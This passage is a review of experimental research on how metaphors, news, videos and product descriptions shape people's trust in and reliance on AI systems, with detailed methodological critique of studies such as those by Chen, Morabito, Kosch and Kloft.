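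### The metaphors people use for AI

People's metaphors for AI help show what they think they are trusting, which is hard to learn from a trust rating. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked nearly 13,000 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 to complete the sentence "AI is like … because …". Software grouped the 11,790 usable answers by meaning, and the researchers merged the groups into 20 common metaphors. The most frequent were a tool (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%) and an assistant (8%). About 1% compared AI to a god and 0.5% to a thief.

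These comparisons are rough mental models of AI. Someone who compares it to a library may expect it to look facts up and be unprepared for it to invent one, while someone who compares it to a child probably expects mistakes. One respondent compared AI to an uncle who is right half the time, which is close to an estimate of accuracy, but few answers were that specific.

Cheng and colleagues used language models to score how human-like, warm and competent each metaphor made AI sound. The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% over the period and average warmth rose by 41%, while average competence fell by 8%. So Americans came to describe AI as friendlier and slightly less able while the systems were improving. The 41% is a change in a similarity score with no natural unit, so it does not mean that 41% more people saw AI as warm. The scoring was also imperfect, since it rated "It grinds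 my gears" as warm.

People whose metaphors for AI sounded warmer and more competent reported more trust in AI and more willingness to adopt it. Demographics, frequency of AI use and the date of the response explained 12% of the variation in trust, and adding the metaphors and their scores raised this to 21%. "God" and "brain" were associated with higher trust and "thief" with lower trust. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot show causes. A person who already trusts AI may pick a flattering metaphor, and because everyone gave a metaphor before rating their trust, choosing one may have influenced the rating. A few answers mentioned the Terminator, but most did not indicate where the metaphor came from.

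### Why people who know less about AI may want it more

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found in most of seven studies, using data from before 2025, that people who knew less about AI were more open to using it. In four polls, however, between 64% and 74% of respondents predicted that people who know more about AI would want to use it more, and all 36 executives surveyed at a European insurer said they would target customers who know more.

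In Study 1, countries with more AI talent, judged by jobs, courses and programming activity, were less receptive to AI products in a 2021 survey. The other six studies gave individuals a 17- or 25-question quiz about AI and measured their *receptivity*, or inclination to use AI.

| Study | Participants | What receptivity meant | Change per extra correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use a chatbot for writing assignments (1 to 5) | −0.05 |
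| 3 | 401 online workers | Reported use of AI tools in the past six months (1 to 5) | −0.09 |
| 4 | 1,006 US adults | Preferring AI to a human for five tasks (1 to 7) | −0.10 |
| 5 | 1,000 online participants | Agreement with four statements about AI products and companies (1 to 7) | −0.04 |
| 6 | 1,099 online workers | Preferring AI to a human for 26 tasks (1 to 7) | −0.05 |
| 7 | 1,006 consumers | Preferring AI to a human for ten tasks (1 to 7) | −0.12 or +0.08, depending on the tasks |

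Tully and colleagues think people who understand AI less are more receptive to it because it seems magical to them. In Study 4, participants with lower scores agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", and this statistically accounted for part of their greater receptivity. In Study 5, they also reported more awe. Yet they rated AI as less capable than high scorers did, and they were more afraid of what it would do to humanity.

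Study 7 tested the explanation by varying the tasks. If AI seems magical to people who know less about it because it does things that appear to need a human mind, they should not be more willing to use it for tasks that don't. Half of the participants considered tasks such as writing an opinionated editorial, and those who knew less about AI were again more willing to hand them over. The other half considered tasks such as checking a news outlet's facts and sources, and those who knew more about AI were more willing. This is the strongest evidence for the explanation because the researchers assigned the tasks.

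The effects on individuals were mostly small. The published statistics imply that quiz scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in receptivity in Study 4 and 0.5% in Study 5. Careless answering may also have contributed to the link between lower scores and greater receptivity. A person who clicks at random will do badly on the quiz and give middling ratings, which seem receptive by comparison when most people prefer a human. In Study 2, 42% of the students failed an attention check. The result held without them, and the later studies screened out people who failed such checks, so carelessness probably does not explain the whole link.

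If the magic explanation is right, correcting someone's estimate of an AI's accuracy might do little to change their enthusiasm, because the enthusiasm does not rest on that estimate. People who are receptive to AI do not necessarily over-rely on it, however. None of the seven studies recorded whether participants accepted right answers more often than wrong ones, so people who know less about AI and are enthusiastic about it could still use it carefully. Tully and colleagues suggest that companies could promote AI's "aura of magic" to people who know little about it, though they warn against exploiting these people. They measured knowledge without trying to change it, so their results cannot show that taking a course on AI would reduce people's enthusiasm or that seeing it advertised as magical would increase it.

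## Experiments on news and public messages about AI

Experiments can test whether public messages about AI change what people think of it, which surveys leave unresolved. They randomly assign people to see different messages, so a clear difference between the groups must come from the message. Most of these experiments measure what people believe about AI or what they say they would do with it. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also measured whether people accepted an AI's answers. The messages clearly changed people's beliefs but hardly changed how often they accepted the AI's answers overall.

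### Machines, tools and companions

Chen and colleagues made three videos about language models, each just under five minutes long. All three had the same narrator, a similar introduction and conclusion, and a passage on how models learn from text. The machine video also explained how a model predicts the next word. The tool video listed uses for language models and gave tips on writing requests. The companion video presented language models as social partners, compared talking to one with talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you", and called them "social and intelligent beings".

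In November 2024, 470 American adults with little knowledge of AI watched one of the videos or none. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired. People who watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. Their ratings were about half a point higher for cognitive capacities (5.00 compared with 4.47) and emotional ones (2.15 compared with 1.62), but no higher for bodily ones. The difference remained when the researchers left out five capacities that the video had mentioned, so viewers were not just repeating what they had heard. Their average rating for emotional capacities was still near the bottom of the scale, so they had not become convinced that chatbots have feelings.

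Attributing more of a mind to a model did not mean trusting it more. The companion group reported the lowest trust in language models' output (4.31 out of 7), and the tool group reported the highest (4.77). People who had watched the tool or machine video were also more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted than people who had watched no video.

### Whether the videos changed reliance

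Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment in August 2025 with 604 new participants and added a test of reliance. The companion video again raised belief in the models' mental capacities. Each participant also answered eight obscure two-option questions, such as whether people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal in Jamaica. An answer from a fictitious AI called Theta appeared beside each question, and the researchers counted how often participants chose the same answer as Theta.

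They did so 75.8% of the time after no video, 75.1% after the machine video, 74.4% after the tool video and 76.6% after the companion video. Each figure has a margin of error of about five points, so chance could easily explain the differences. Agreement was lowest after the tool video, which had produced the most trust in the first study.

Theta was wrong on half of the questions, and it contradicted itself on half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones. For Port Royal, where diving is possible, the four versions went roughly like this:

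| | Consistent | Self-contradictory |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Yes, divers can explore the remains | Yes, but the government has completely banned diving there |
| Wrong | No, the water is too deep | No, but it is a popular diving spot |

The researchers varied correctness and consistency separately because an earlier experiment, whose questions they reused, had included no correct answers that contradicted themselves. If people reject contradictory answers in such a design, they may know the answers are false or may only have noticed the contradiction. Adding correct answers that contradict themselves lets researchers tell these explanations apart.

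Participants responded to contradictions, accepting 85% of consistent answers and 62% of contradictory ones. But they accepted wrong answers more often than right ones (79.7% compared with 70.7%). This difference falls just short of statistical significance, and Chen and colleagues suggest that it arose because people started with mistaken ideas about the questions. Participants' final answers were right about 45% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

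People who watched the machine video did accept fewer of the contradictory answers (57%, compared with about 64% in the other groups), and they accepted consistent answers at least as often. Chen and colleagues conclude that thinking of a language model as a machine may help people stay vigilant. This was one of several comparisons, so the result needs to be replicated.

Extra vigilance could not have improved anyone's score in this experiment, because contradictory answers were right just as often as consistent ones. It might help more in ordinary use, since an answer that contradicts itself must contain at least one false statement. The researchers did not test whether any video affected acceptance of right and wrong answers differently, because they had chosen questions that participants were unlikely to know. The experiment therefore does not show whether a message can help people tell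 right answers from wrong ones.

Using the AI may also have weakened the message's effect. About half of the participants rated the models' mental capacities after working with Theta, and the rest did so before. In the companion group, those who had already used Theta rated cognitive capacities 5.41, compared with 5.83 among those who had not. The tool group showed a similar drop, but there was no clear change across all the groups combined.

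### News about AI and news about other science

Chen and colleagues included a group that watched nothing, which shows what people believed without a message. Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) had no such group in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*. In spring 2024, they gave 1,491 members of a representative US panel three one-paragraph texts about language, medicine and dating, drawn from science and news websites. Half read about advances in AI and half about advances in other science. After each text, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I trust this innovation/advance based on the information provided".

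People trusted the AI advances less in all three fields, by 0.23 standard deviations in medicine (a small gap), 0.75 in language and 1.22 in dating (a very large gap). A standard deviation measures how widely people's ratings vary. Nikolova and Angrisani suggest that the gap was smallest in medicine because people are hopeful about better diagnosis and treatment.

The gap may also be smallest in medicine because the two medical texts were the most alike. One group read about an AI that detects cervical cancer and the other about an experimental treatment for ovarian cancer, so both were judging a medical technology. In language, one group read about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and the other about how babies learn from the rhythm of speech. In dating, one group read about chatbots such as Replika, which some people treat as romantic partners, and the other about the role of two brain chemicals in love.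 Trusting a chatbot as a partner is different from trusting a finding about the brain.

The comparison also cannot show whether reading about AI raised or lowered trust in it. Suppose readers rated their trust in an AI advance at 3.0 out of 5 and in a scientific one at 3.7. If people who had read nothing would have rated the AI advance at 2.6, the article raised trust, and if they would have rated it at 3.4, the article lowered trust. The gap between the two kinds of news is 0.7 in both cases. Nikolova and Angrisani's statement that exposure to the AI texts "decreases trust" is therefore true only relative to the other texts. To measure the effect of AI news, researchers would need to ask about the same AI system in a group that had read nothing about it. To measure the effect of the label "AI", they could give two groups the same description of a cancer test, except that only one group is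 told the test uses AI.

### Autonomy and sentience

News and fiction often portray AI as both acting on its own and having feelings. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026; published online December 2025) separated the two ideas in four experiments with 2,702 American adults. Participants read about Corion, a fictional assistant that does calculations and looks up information. In the autonomous version, Corion switched itself on when a breeze cooled the room and decided to read about wind instead of doing its calculations. In the sentient version, it felt intense pleasure at the breeze. Control groups read that Corion could not do these things.

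The first experiment varied autonomy and the second varied sentience. Both seem to have run before ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The effects below are in standard deviations.

| What participants rated | Effect of describing Corion as autonomous | Effect of describing Corion as sentient |
|---|---|---|
| The quality described | 3.20 | 2.91 |
| Corion's mind in general | 1.47 | 2.14 |
| The other quality, which the text did not mention | 1.30 | 1.64 |
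| Whether AIs deserve good treatment | 0.44 | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Whether AI is harmful | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Support for bans on advanced AI | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.30 |

The top row mainly confirms that people had read the text. The third row is more informative because it shows people inferring one quality from another. Neither text discussed autonomy, but people who read that Corion had feelings rated its autonomy about 37 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, than people who read that it had no feelings. A story about an AI's emotions could therefore lead people to expect it to act independently.

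The effects were smaller for questions about AI in general than for questions about Corion, and the smallest effects were the least reliable. In the third and fourth experiments, some participants read that Corion was sentient but not autonomous, or autonomous but not sentient. Describing Corion as autonomous again made AI seem slightly more harmful, but describing it as sentient no longer did. The sentient description had raised support for bans in the second experiment, but it lowered support in the third and had no effect in the fourth. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that sentience had seemed threatening earlier because readers assumed a sentient AI would also be autonomous.

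Participants in the four experiments did not use an AI or judge its answers. Their ratings therefore do not show whether someone who thinks an AI sets its own goals would supervise it more closely or leave it alone because it seems able to manage.

### Alarming news and films

There seem to be no randomised studies of films, fiction or alarming news that record whether people accept an AI's answers. The closest studies measure intentions. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (2025), Merritt, Dominski and colleagues showed two-minute videos to almost 2,000 managers in the US and the UK in November 2025. One video summarised evidence that AI raises productivity, another evidence that it displaces workers, and a control video gave neutral facts about AI companies.

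The video about displaced workers lowered managers' intentions to adopt or promote AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two-thirds of the managers who saw it scored below the control group's average. Managers who saw this video also planned to employ fewer people, so they were not avoiding AI to protect jobs. The productivity video had no significant effect on average, probably because over 70% of the managers already felt positive about AI. It did make managers whose teams seldom used AI more inclined to promote it. This fits the updating model, in which a claim has more influence on people with less evidence of their own.

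The video about displaced workers implied that AI is capable, as do press reports that AI will replace accountants. Managers who watched it may have planned to use AI less because they disliked the consequences, so their plans do not predict whether they would accept fewer of an AI's answers. They also stated these plans right after the video, and the researchers did not check what they later did.

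Evidence on films is older and weaker. *AI trust and AI fears* (Polonski, 2018) describes an experiment from December 2017 in which people answered questions before and after watching films such as *Terminator*, *Her* and *Ex Machina*. Whether the film was hopeful or bleak, optimists became keener to automate everyday tasks and sceptics became more guarded. Polonski attributes this to confirmation bias, the tendency of people to read evidence as support for what they already think. The article gives no sample size and mentions no comparison group that watched films on other subjects, so the result is best treated as a hypothesis.

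A larger experiment from 2023, by contrast, gave evidence against confirmation bias. Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv gave more than 1,500 online workers tasks assigned by either a human manager or an algorithm, and some of the tasks involved reading experts' comments on AI. Favourable comments made even sceptical workers more supportive of using AI in government, and the change was still visible days later. Having an algorithm as a boss affected how satisfied the workers were and how well they performed, but not their views on AI in public policy, according to King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public*. Opinions about AI and behaviour towards it can evidently respond to different things, although working for an algorithm is not the same as relying on its advice.

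### Do messages change beliefs more than reliance?

These experiments suggest that messages change people's beliefs about AI more easily than they change whether people accept its answers. But only Chen and colleagues measured both, and their experiment could have missed a modest effect on reliance. Participants who credited language models with more cognitive ability agreed with Theta more often. If the belief caused the agreement, one extra point on the seven-point scale would raise agreement from about 75% to 78%. The companion video raised those ratings by about half a point in the first study, so it should have raised agreement by only about one and a half percentage points. The experiment could not reliably detect an effect that small, because its margins of error were five percentage points.

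Belief ratings may also exaggerate the contrast between beliefs and reliance. People who have just watched a video calling language models social beings can easily guess what answer the researchers expect when asked whether the models have intentions. They will find it much harder to guess how the video should affect their answer to a question about scuba diving. If some participants try to give the expected answer, ratings will move more than reliance even when the message has little real influence on either.

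Messages about AI do not always change how people rate it. Guidi, Reina and colleagues tested this with 280 Italian adults in *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI* (2025). Some participants read a text about the history of AI, others read one about its technical features and abilities, and a control group read a recipe for tiramisu. Everyone then rated imagined AI systems for medicine, insurance and relationships. Neither AI text significantly changed trust or stated willingness to follow the system's advice, compared with the recipe. Participants found the technical text the hardest to understand, which may have weakened its effect. The system's purpose made much more difference, and participants trusted insurance systems most and relationship systems least.

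A possible exception in the other direction comes from *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), in which some participants saw a general warning before talking to a language model that tried to change their views. According to the title, the warning helped protect them from persuasion. Being persuaded by an AI is a form of accepting its output, so a short message can apparently affect acceptance in at least some settings.

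Exposure may have been too brief in nearly all of these studies. Five minutes of video is little compared with years of headlines, advertisements and conversations, and repeated messages might eventually change reliance as well as belief. But everyday messages might equally have less effect than the laboratory results imply, because people hear conflicting claims and can ignore them. Chen and colleagues therefore call for longer studies with repeated and contradictory messages.

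The materials were also artificial. Corion does not exist, and Theta gave wrong answers and contradicted itself far more often than people would normally expect of a current chatbot. These visible faults may have outweighed any effect of the videos. The study by Pauketat and colleagues belongs to a tradition of using experiments to simulate future technologies. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) acknowledge in *The Science Fiction Science Method* that this approach faces "serious validity threats". They propose more immersive methods, which would let participants experience an imagined technology more fully than they could by reading about it.

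Perhaps the most important limitation is that Theta's users had little way to check its answers. People who know nothing about Port Royal have few reasons to reject a confident paragraph about it, whether they think of the AI as a friend or a machine. In ordinary use they could search the web or ask someone, and a message about AI might change how often they do. An experiment that lets participants spend time or money to check each answer could detect such a change, even if they still agreed with the AI just as often in the end.

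The content of the messages may also explain why reliance barely changed. Chen and colleagues didn't state in any of their scripts how often language models get facts wrong, and a video about friendship or word prediction has little to do with whether a particular answer is true. In Pauketat and colleagues' experiments, effects were largest on the quality that the text described and smaller on less closely related questions. If the same pattern holds for reliance, direct claims about accuracy, like those companies make in product descriptions, should affect acceptance of answers more.

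## Experiments on product descriptions and advertising

If direct claims about a system affect reliance more than general messages do, the effect should appear in experiments on product descriptions. Researchers usually describe a system in different ways and compare how people rate it and work with it. The descriptions often change what people expect and sometimes change how they behave. Hardly any of the experiments recorded whether the descriptions made people accept more wrong answers, so that effect remains largely unknown.

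### One chatbot under three descriptions

Morabito and colleagues came closest to testing ordinary product marketing. They gave 162 American online workers a real chatbot and a landing page that introduced it. The page showed a model's name, release year and scores from one to four for reasoning, speed and creativity, next to the scores of related models. The chatbot ran on one of three models from OpenAI (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-5) or three from Anthropic (Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku or Claude Sonnet 4). The page described one of the three models from the same company, but often not the one the chatbot used.

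| Model in use | Page for the weakest model | Page for the middle model | Page for the strongest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | Matched | Oversold | Oversold |
| Middle | Undersold | Matched | Oversold |
| Strongest | Undersold | Undersold | Matched |

Each of the nine groups had 18 people, so the oversold, matched and undersold conditions had 54 participants each. Before using the chatbot, participants rated it as follows.

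| Group | Perceived intelligence (1 to 7) | Expected usefulness and ease of use (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Oversold | 5.46 | 4.21 |
| Matched | 5.33 | 4.05 |
| Undersold | 4.79 | 3.96 |

Oversold participants rated the model's intelligence 0.67 points higher than undersold participants did, a gap of about two-thirds of a standard deviation. This understates the page's influence, because a third of each group saw the page for the middle model. The grid implies that ratings were about one point higher with the strongest model's page than with the weakest model's.

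The matched group's average rating is probably much closer to the oversold group's by chance, so it is weak evidence that underselling lowers expectations more than overselling raises them. Before using the chatbot, participants could not tell whether the page was accurate. The matched group saw all three pages equally often, so its average should fall halfway between the other two, at about 5.13.

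According to the paper's description of the procedure, participants gave these first ratings before they saw the landing page. If so, the page could not have caused the gap. This is probably an error in the write-up, because the rest of the paper treats the ratings as responses to the page, and chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 1,000 experiments.

### Whether the gap lasted

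Participants then used the chatbot to recreate a target picture, write a message applying for a sales job and invent funny phrases from sets of letters, such as "Cats Request Tuna Weekends" for CRTW. Afterwards they rated the chatbot again. Those to whom it had been undersold raised their ratings and those to whom it had been oversold lowered theirs, so the gap between the groups narrowed.

Morabito and colleagues conclude that the gap in ratings between the groups did not fully close after use, but they report no significance test for the gap that remained. They tested the ratings before use and the change in ratings. A difference in how much the groups changed shows that the gap narrowed, but not whether any of it remained. If ratings were as spread out after use as before, the remaining gap in perceived intelligence would have to exceed about 0.39 points, nearly 60% of the original gap,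 to be statistically significant. If half of the original gap had remained, an experiment of this size would have had only about a 40% chance of detecting it.

The grid also makes a lasting effect harder to find. Two-thirds of the oversold participants used the weakest models and none used the strongest, while the reverse was true of the undersold participants. If people rate better models higher after using them, the undersold group's ratings would rise and the gap between the groups would shrink, even if everyone still believed the page. A cleaner test would compare the final ratings of people who used the same model after reading different pages.

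Ratings rose most among people who felt the chatbot had exceeded their expectations, as expectation-disconfirmation theory predicts, and among those who had become more confident working with it. The grades their work received did not predict the change. The link with expectations is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who enjoyed the session would probably answer both sets of questions favourably.

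### Prompting style and the quality of the work

On the letters task, oversold participants sent more and shorter messages, with less time between them. More of their messages were bare commands such as "Try again", whereas undersold participants more often built on the chatbot's last suggestion. Oversold participants also submitted phrases closer to the chatbot's wording. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity was 0.32 for them and 0.17 for undersold participants. For the job messages, similarity was close to 0.9 whichever page people had read, so most people submitted something very like the chatbot's draft.

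The descriptions may not have caused all of these differences. Someone who keeps getting poor suggestions will type "Try again" whatever description they read, and most oversold participants had the weakest model. The published comparisons of prompting style do not adjust for this. The copying result is harder to explain this way. If copying depended only on the real model's strength, the matched group, which used all three models equally often, would have averaged about 0.25, halfway between the other two groups, but it averaged 0.15. An exaggerated description may therefore have encouraged copying, which is the closest thing to reliance that Morabito and colleagues measured.

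The letters task always came last, so its larger differences could reflect either its open-endedness or the time people had already spent with the chatbot. Morabito and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which. They also did not correct their p-values for the number of comparisons. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one by chance alone, and the more comparisons there are, the more often chance will produce a small p-value. The researchers logged 17 measures of behaviour on each of three tasks, and 51 comparisons would yield two or three "significant" differences even if the descriptions had no effect. The copying result (p = 0.001) and the first gap in perceived intelligence (p = 0.0009) would survive a correction for several comparisons, but the first gap in expected usefulness (p = 0.029) probably would not.

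Each step up in the model's actual strength raised the quality of the finished work by 0.44 standard deviations, while the description made no significant difference. The description may still have had an effect, because the published figures imply that, with the same model, participants whose model was oversold could have produced work anywhere from 0.2 standard deviations worse to almost 0.8 better than those whose model was undersold.

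GPT-5 graded all of the work, including work that people had produced with GPT-5. Its scores correlated at 0.30 with the average of three human raters' scores, about as well as the raters' scores correlated with one another. The correlation was higher for work done with Claude models (0.48) than for work done with GPT models (0.18). Scores this noisy can reveal a large difference between models but could miss a modest effect of the description, or a link between the quality of someone's work and their change of opinion. The evidence is therefore too weak to show what the paper's title suggests, that people rate "the pitch" and ignore the product.

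### Why this was not a test of over-reliance

None of the three tasks required participants to judge whether an answer was true. A funny phrase cannot be false, and truth did not count toward the scores for the job messages. GPT-5, for example, gave full marks to a message that listed precise sales figures for a fictional applicant.

Morabito and colleagues explain that when people take advice, a change in trust can easily change their accuracy, because deciding whether to accept the advice also determines whether their answer is right. A chatbot used for writing produces a draft whether or not people trust it, so trust can change without affecting the result. Morabito and colleagues' finding that descriptions did not clearly affect quality is therefore no evidence that overselling a medical chatbot would be harmless. Copying a chatbot's wording does little harm in a word game, but it could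 do serious harm if the wording included the wrong dose.

### When a modest description earns better ratings

An older experiment found that describing an AI agent modestly led people to rate it higher after using it. Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 260 people to plan a trip with what they believed was an AI agent. Participants first read a metaphor that made the agent sound more competent, such as "shrewd executive", or less competent, such as "toddler". Hidden human operators played the agent without knowing which metaphor each participant had read.

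People who had read a metaphor that implied low competence found the agent more usable and were more willing to adopt it and cooperate with it. By contrast, people who expected a warm agent rated it more favourably. In a follow-up study, people who had not yet used the agents preferred to try those that sounded competent and warm. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that describing a product as highly competent may attract users who then abandon it.

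This is the case in the earlier satisfaction formula where disappointment outweighs the direct effect of expectations. If a gap in favour of oversold models remained in Morabito and colleagues' experiment, expectations outweighed disappointment there. The size of the surprise may explain the difference. A "toddler" that plans a trip as well as an adult is much more surprising than a chatbot that does slightly better than its score of two out of four.

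### Describing a chatbot as caring or manipulative

Some descriptions concern a system's motives instead of its ability. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (2023), Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and colleagues told 310 participants that a mental health chatbot cared about them, would try to manipulate them or had no motives. The participants then talked to it for about 30 minutes to decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. Half used a chatbot built on GPT-3, an early large language model, and half used a version of ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s.

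Participants more readily believed that a chatbot was caring than that it was manipulative. MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports that 88% of those told the chatbot was caring believed it afterwards, while only 44% of those told it was manipulative did. In the neutral group, 79% thought it had no motives. The caring group also rated the chatbot as more effective at giving mental health advice. The effects were stronger with GPT-3 than with ELIZA.

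The descriptions also affected the tone of the conversations. People who believed the chatbot was caring wrote more positively, it replied more positively, and the tone improved as the conversation went on. The tone worsened among people who believed it was manipulative. Because a chatbot responds to the user's tone, a description of its motives can partly make itself true, unlike a claim that it is good at arithmetic.

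Pataranutaporn and colleagues report that people who perceived a caring motive in the chatbot found it more trustworthy. That perception may not have caused the trust, because the researchers randomly assigned the descriptions but not what people believed, and people who come to see a chatbot as caring may be more trusting to begin with. MIT News suggests that similar statements could lead people to follow incorrect advice. This is plausible, but ratings and the tone of a conversation cannot show whether people would follow it.

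### Believing in an AI that does nothing

Researchers can isolate the effect of a description by describing an AI that does not exist. They call the result a placebo effect, after the improvement patients may feel from a pill with no active ingredient.

In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), Kosch, Welsch and colleagues told some participants that an AI would adjust the difficulty of word puzzles to suit them by counting their errors, and told others that it would do so by reading their stress through a webcam. A control group expected no adjustment. Everyone actually got the same 20 puzzles in random order. Among the 255 people analysed, those who had read about the error-counting AI expected to do better than the control group and still rated their performance higher afterwards. The webcam description had no clear effect on either rating.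 Neither description affected accuracy, which was 71% in the error-counting group, 68% in the webcam group and 71% in the control group.

In a second experiment, 75 people solved one set of 40 puzzles with the sham webcam AI and another without it. This time the description raised expectations, perhaps because each person could compare the two conditions directly. Participants expected to solve about three more puzzles with the AI (24.4 compared with 21.1), and afterward they still felt they had performed better with it. They had solved 61.2% with it and 60.8% without it, a difference of less than one puzzle in 40. Few people could tell from memory whether there was a difference that small, which may be why the belief persisted.

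People who expected the largest benefit from the AI also tended to improve the most with it. Kosch and colleagues interpreted this as partial evidence that expectations affect performance. But they did not assign those individual expectations at random, and the description itself made no difference to average accuracy.

### Negative descriptions that failed to remove high expectations

In 2023, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues tried to produce the opposite of a placebo effect by describing an AI negatively (*AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same*). In a laboratory task, 64 people identified letters that flashed on a screen. For half of the trials, a sham AI supposedly monitored their stress through electrodes and adjusted the pace. One group read that the system was reliable and had improved other people's performance. The other read that it was unreliable and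 risky, and that it had worsened people's performance and increased their stress.

Participants still expected the AI to help. On average, they estimated that they would get, or had got, 142 of 200 letters right with the AI on and 130 with it off. Kloft and colleagues found no clear difference between the effects of the two descriptions and concluded that people have an "AI performance bias" that a negative description does not remove.

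The first part of that conclusion is better supported than the second. On the seven-point scale for overall performance, people who read the negative description were about half a point less optimistic than those who read the positive one, with a plausible range from a full point less to almost no difference. So people were still optimistic after reading the negative description, but it may well have reduced their optimism.

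An online follow-up with 90 people supports this interpretation. All of them read the negative description, and about half had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing.

| What people expected from the AI | No need to pass the check | Had to pass the check |
|---|---|---|
| Overall performance (1 to 7, where 4 is neutral) | 5.11 | 4.59 |
| Speed (0 to 100, where 50 is neutral) | 70 | 61 |
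| Extra correct answers out of 200 | 20 | 3 |

People who showed they understood the warning expected much less benefit, although they remained mildly optimistic on the first two measures. Some of the apparent resistance to negative descriptions may therefore come from people not reading them closely. Others read the warning but discounted it, explaining that AI generally improves performance or that its makers would have programmed it to do the task.

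Morabito and colleagues' less flattering landing pages do seem to have lowered expectations. This may be because most product ranges include older or cheaper versions, so people readily believe that one model is weaker than another. They have less reason to believe that someone has built an AI that makes its users perform worse.

Believing that the AI was on had only tiny effects on behaviour in the laboratory. Participants responded in 604 milliseconds on average when they believed the AI was on, compared with 611 when they believed it was off, and got 90.1% of their answers right, compared with 89.4%. Kloft and colleagues also cite an earlier sham-AI study by Villa and colleagues, in which people with high expectations of AI support took greater risks. Greater risk-taking could matter more than a difference of a few milliseconds, because it means people are acting on a false belief about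 the AI's capability.

### Favourable wording and reliance

A company can also describe the same facts in a more or less flattering way. Strunk, Nissen and Smolnik (2025), in *The Effect of Framing AI Characteristics on Trust and Reliance*, tested this with 592 people in an experiment on electricity tariffs whose prices vary over time. They described an AI's autonomy and ability to learn either positively or negatively, without changing the facts. For instance, an AI that acts without asking could be described as saving its users effort or as taking decisions out of their hands.

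Positive descriptions of the AI's learning ability increased trust, and this increase statistically accounted for the effect on reliance. Positive descriptions of its autonomy reduced reliance, but trust did not account for the reduction, so here too trust was a poor guide to reliance. Perhaps praise for an AI's independence reminds people of the control they would give up. An advertisement could therefore make people rely less on the feature it praises. Strunk and colleagues treat reliance as a behavioural response, but a general fall in reliance could mean that people accepted fewer bad recommendations, fewer good ones, or both.

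*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), a study of how people respond to human-like wording in descriptions of AI products, suggests that such wording may influence different groups differently.

The clearest change in behaviour came from describing an AI's values rather than its capability. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) asked 149 people in India and the United States to write short texts with an AI that offered suggestions. Some first saw a chart of the AI's supposed values on subjects such as religion and security. Seeing the chart reduced the share of the final text that came from the AI by an average of 20%. The chart produced no such reduction when it also showed participants' own values for comparison.

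Participants probably relied less on the AI in general, with little sign that they got better at telling good suggestions from bad ones. Most of the suggestions had nothing to do with the values in the chart, so participants had little reason to reject those in particular. Gao and colleagues wanted people to use more of their own words, so a general drop in reliance was a success for them. In a task with right and wrong answers, the same drop could just as easily be under-reliance.

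### Which outcomes were attitudes and which were behaviour

The experiments measured a wide range of outcomes, and many of the behavioural ones have little to do with accepting an AI's answers.

| Study | Attitudes and expectations | Behaviour or performance |
|---|---|---|
| Morabito and colleagues | Intelligence, usefulness, confidence | Prompting style, copying, quality of work |
| Khadpe and colleagues | Usability, intention to adopt, desire to cooperate | Time spent with the agent |
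| Pataranutaporn and colleagues | Trustworthiness, empathy, effectiveness | Tone of conversation |
| Kosch and colleagues | Expected and perceived performance | Puzzles solved |
| Kloft and colleagues | Expected and perceived performance | Speed and accuracy |
| Strunk and colleagues | Trust | Reliance on the AI |
| Gao and colleagues | None among the main outcomes | Share of text from the AI |

Descriptions changed attitudes in most of these studies. They also changed some behaviour, including the tone of conversations and the amount of AI-written text, but had little or no effect on how well people performed. The placebo studies had no AI output to accept, and the output in the writing studies was neither right nor wrong. Other research measures only attitudes. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026), for example, reports an experiment in which people rated an AI assistant on a Reddit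 page immediately after one encounter, and lists measuring behavioural reliance as future work.

To test whether overselling causes over-reliance, researchers could repeat Morabito and colleagues' grid of conditions using questions with known answers instead of creative tasks. They could then compare people who used the same model to see whether a flattering page made them accept more wrong answers, more right ones or both.

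### Claims that AI is better than humans

Advertising that exaggerates an AI's ability can also put people off the company behind it. The startup Artisan AI promoted its AI worker with the slogan "Stop Hiring Humans". The American Marketing Association's *Think Twice Before Marketing AI as "Better than Humans"* summarises four experiments on such claims. Presenting AI as superior to people made consumers see it as a threat to humanity, which lowered their opinion of the brand and made them more inclined to boycott it. People who were anxious about AI reacted most strongly, while those with little anxiety were neutral.

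The researchers also tested adding a reassuring message to the claim. According to the American Marketing Association, emphasising that the AI is not conscious and is superior only at particular tasks made people feel less threatened and improved their opinions of the brand. Such a message could also give people a more accurate understanding of the AI, but the experiments do not show whether it would help them decide which answers to accept.

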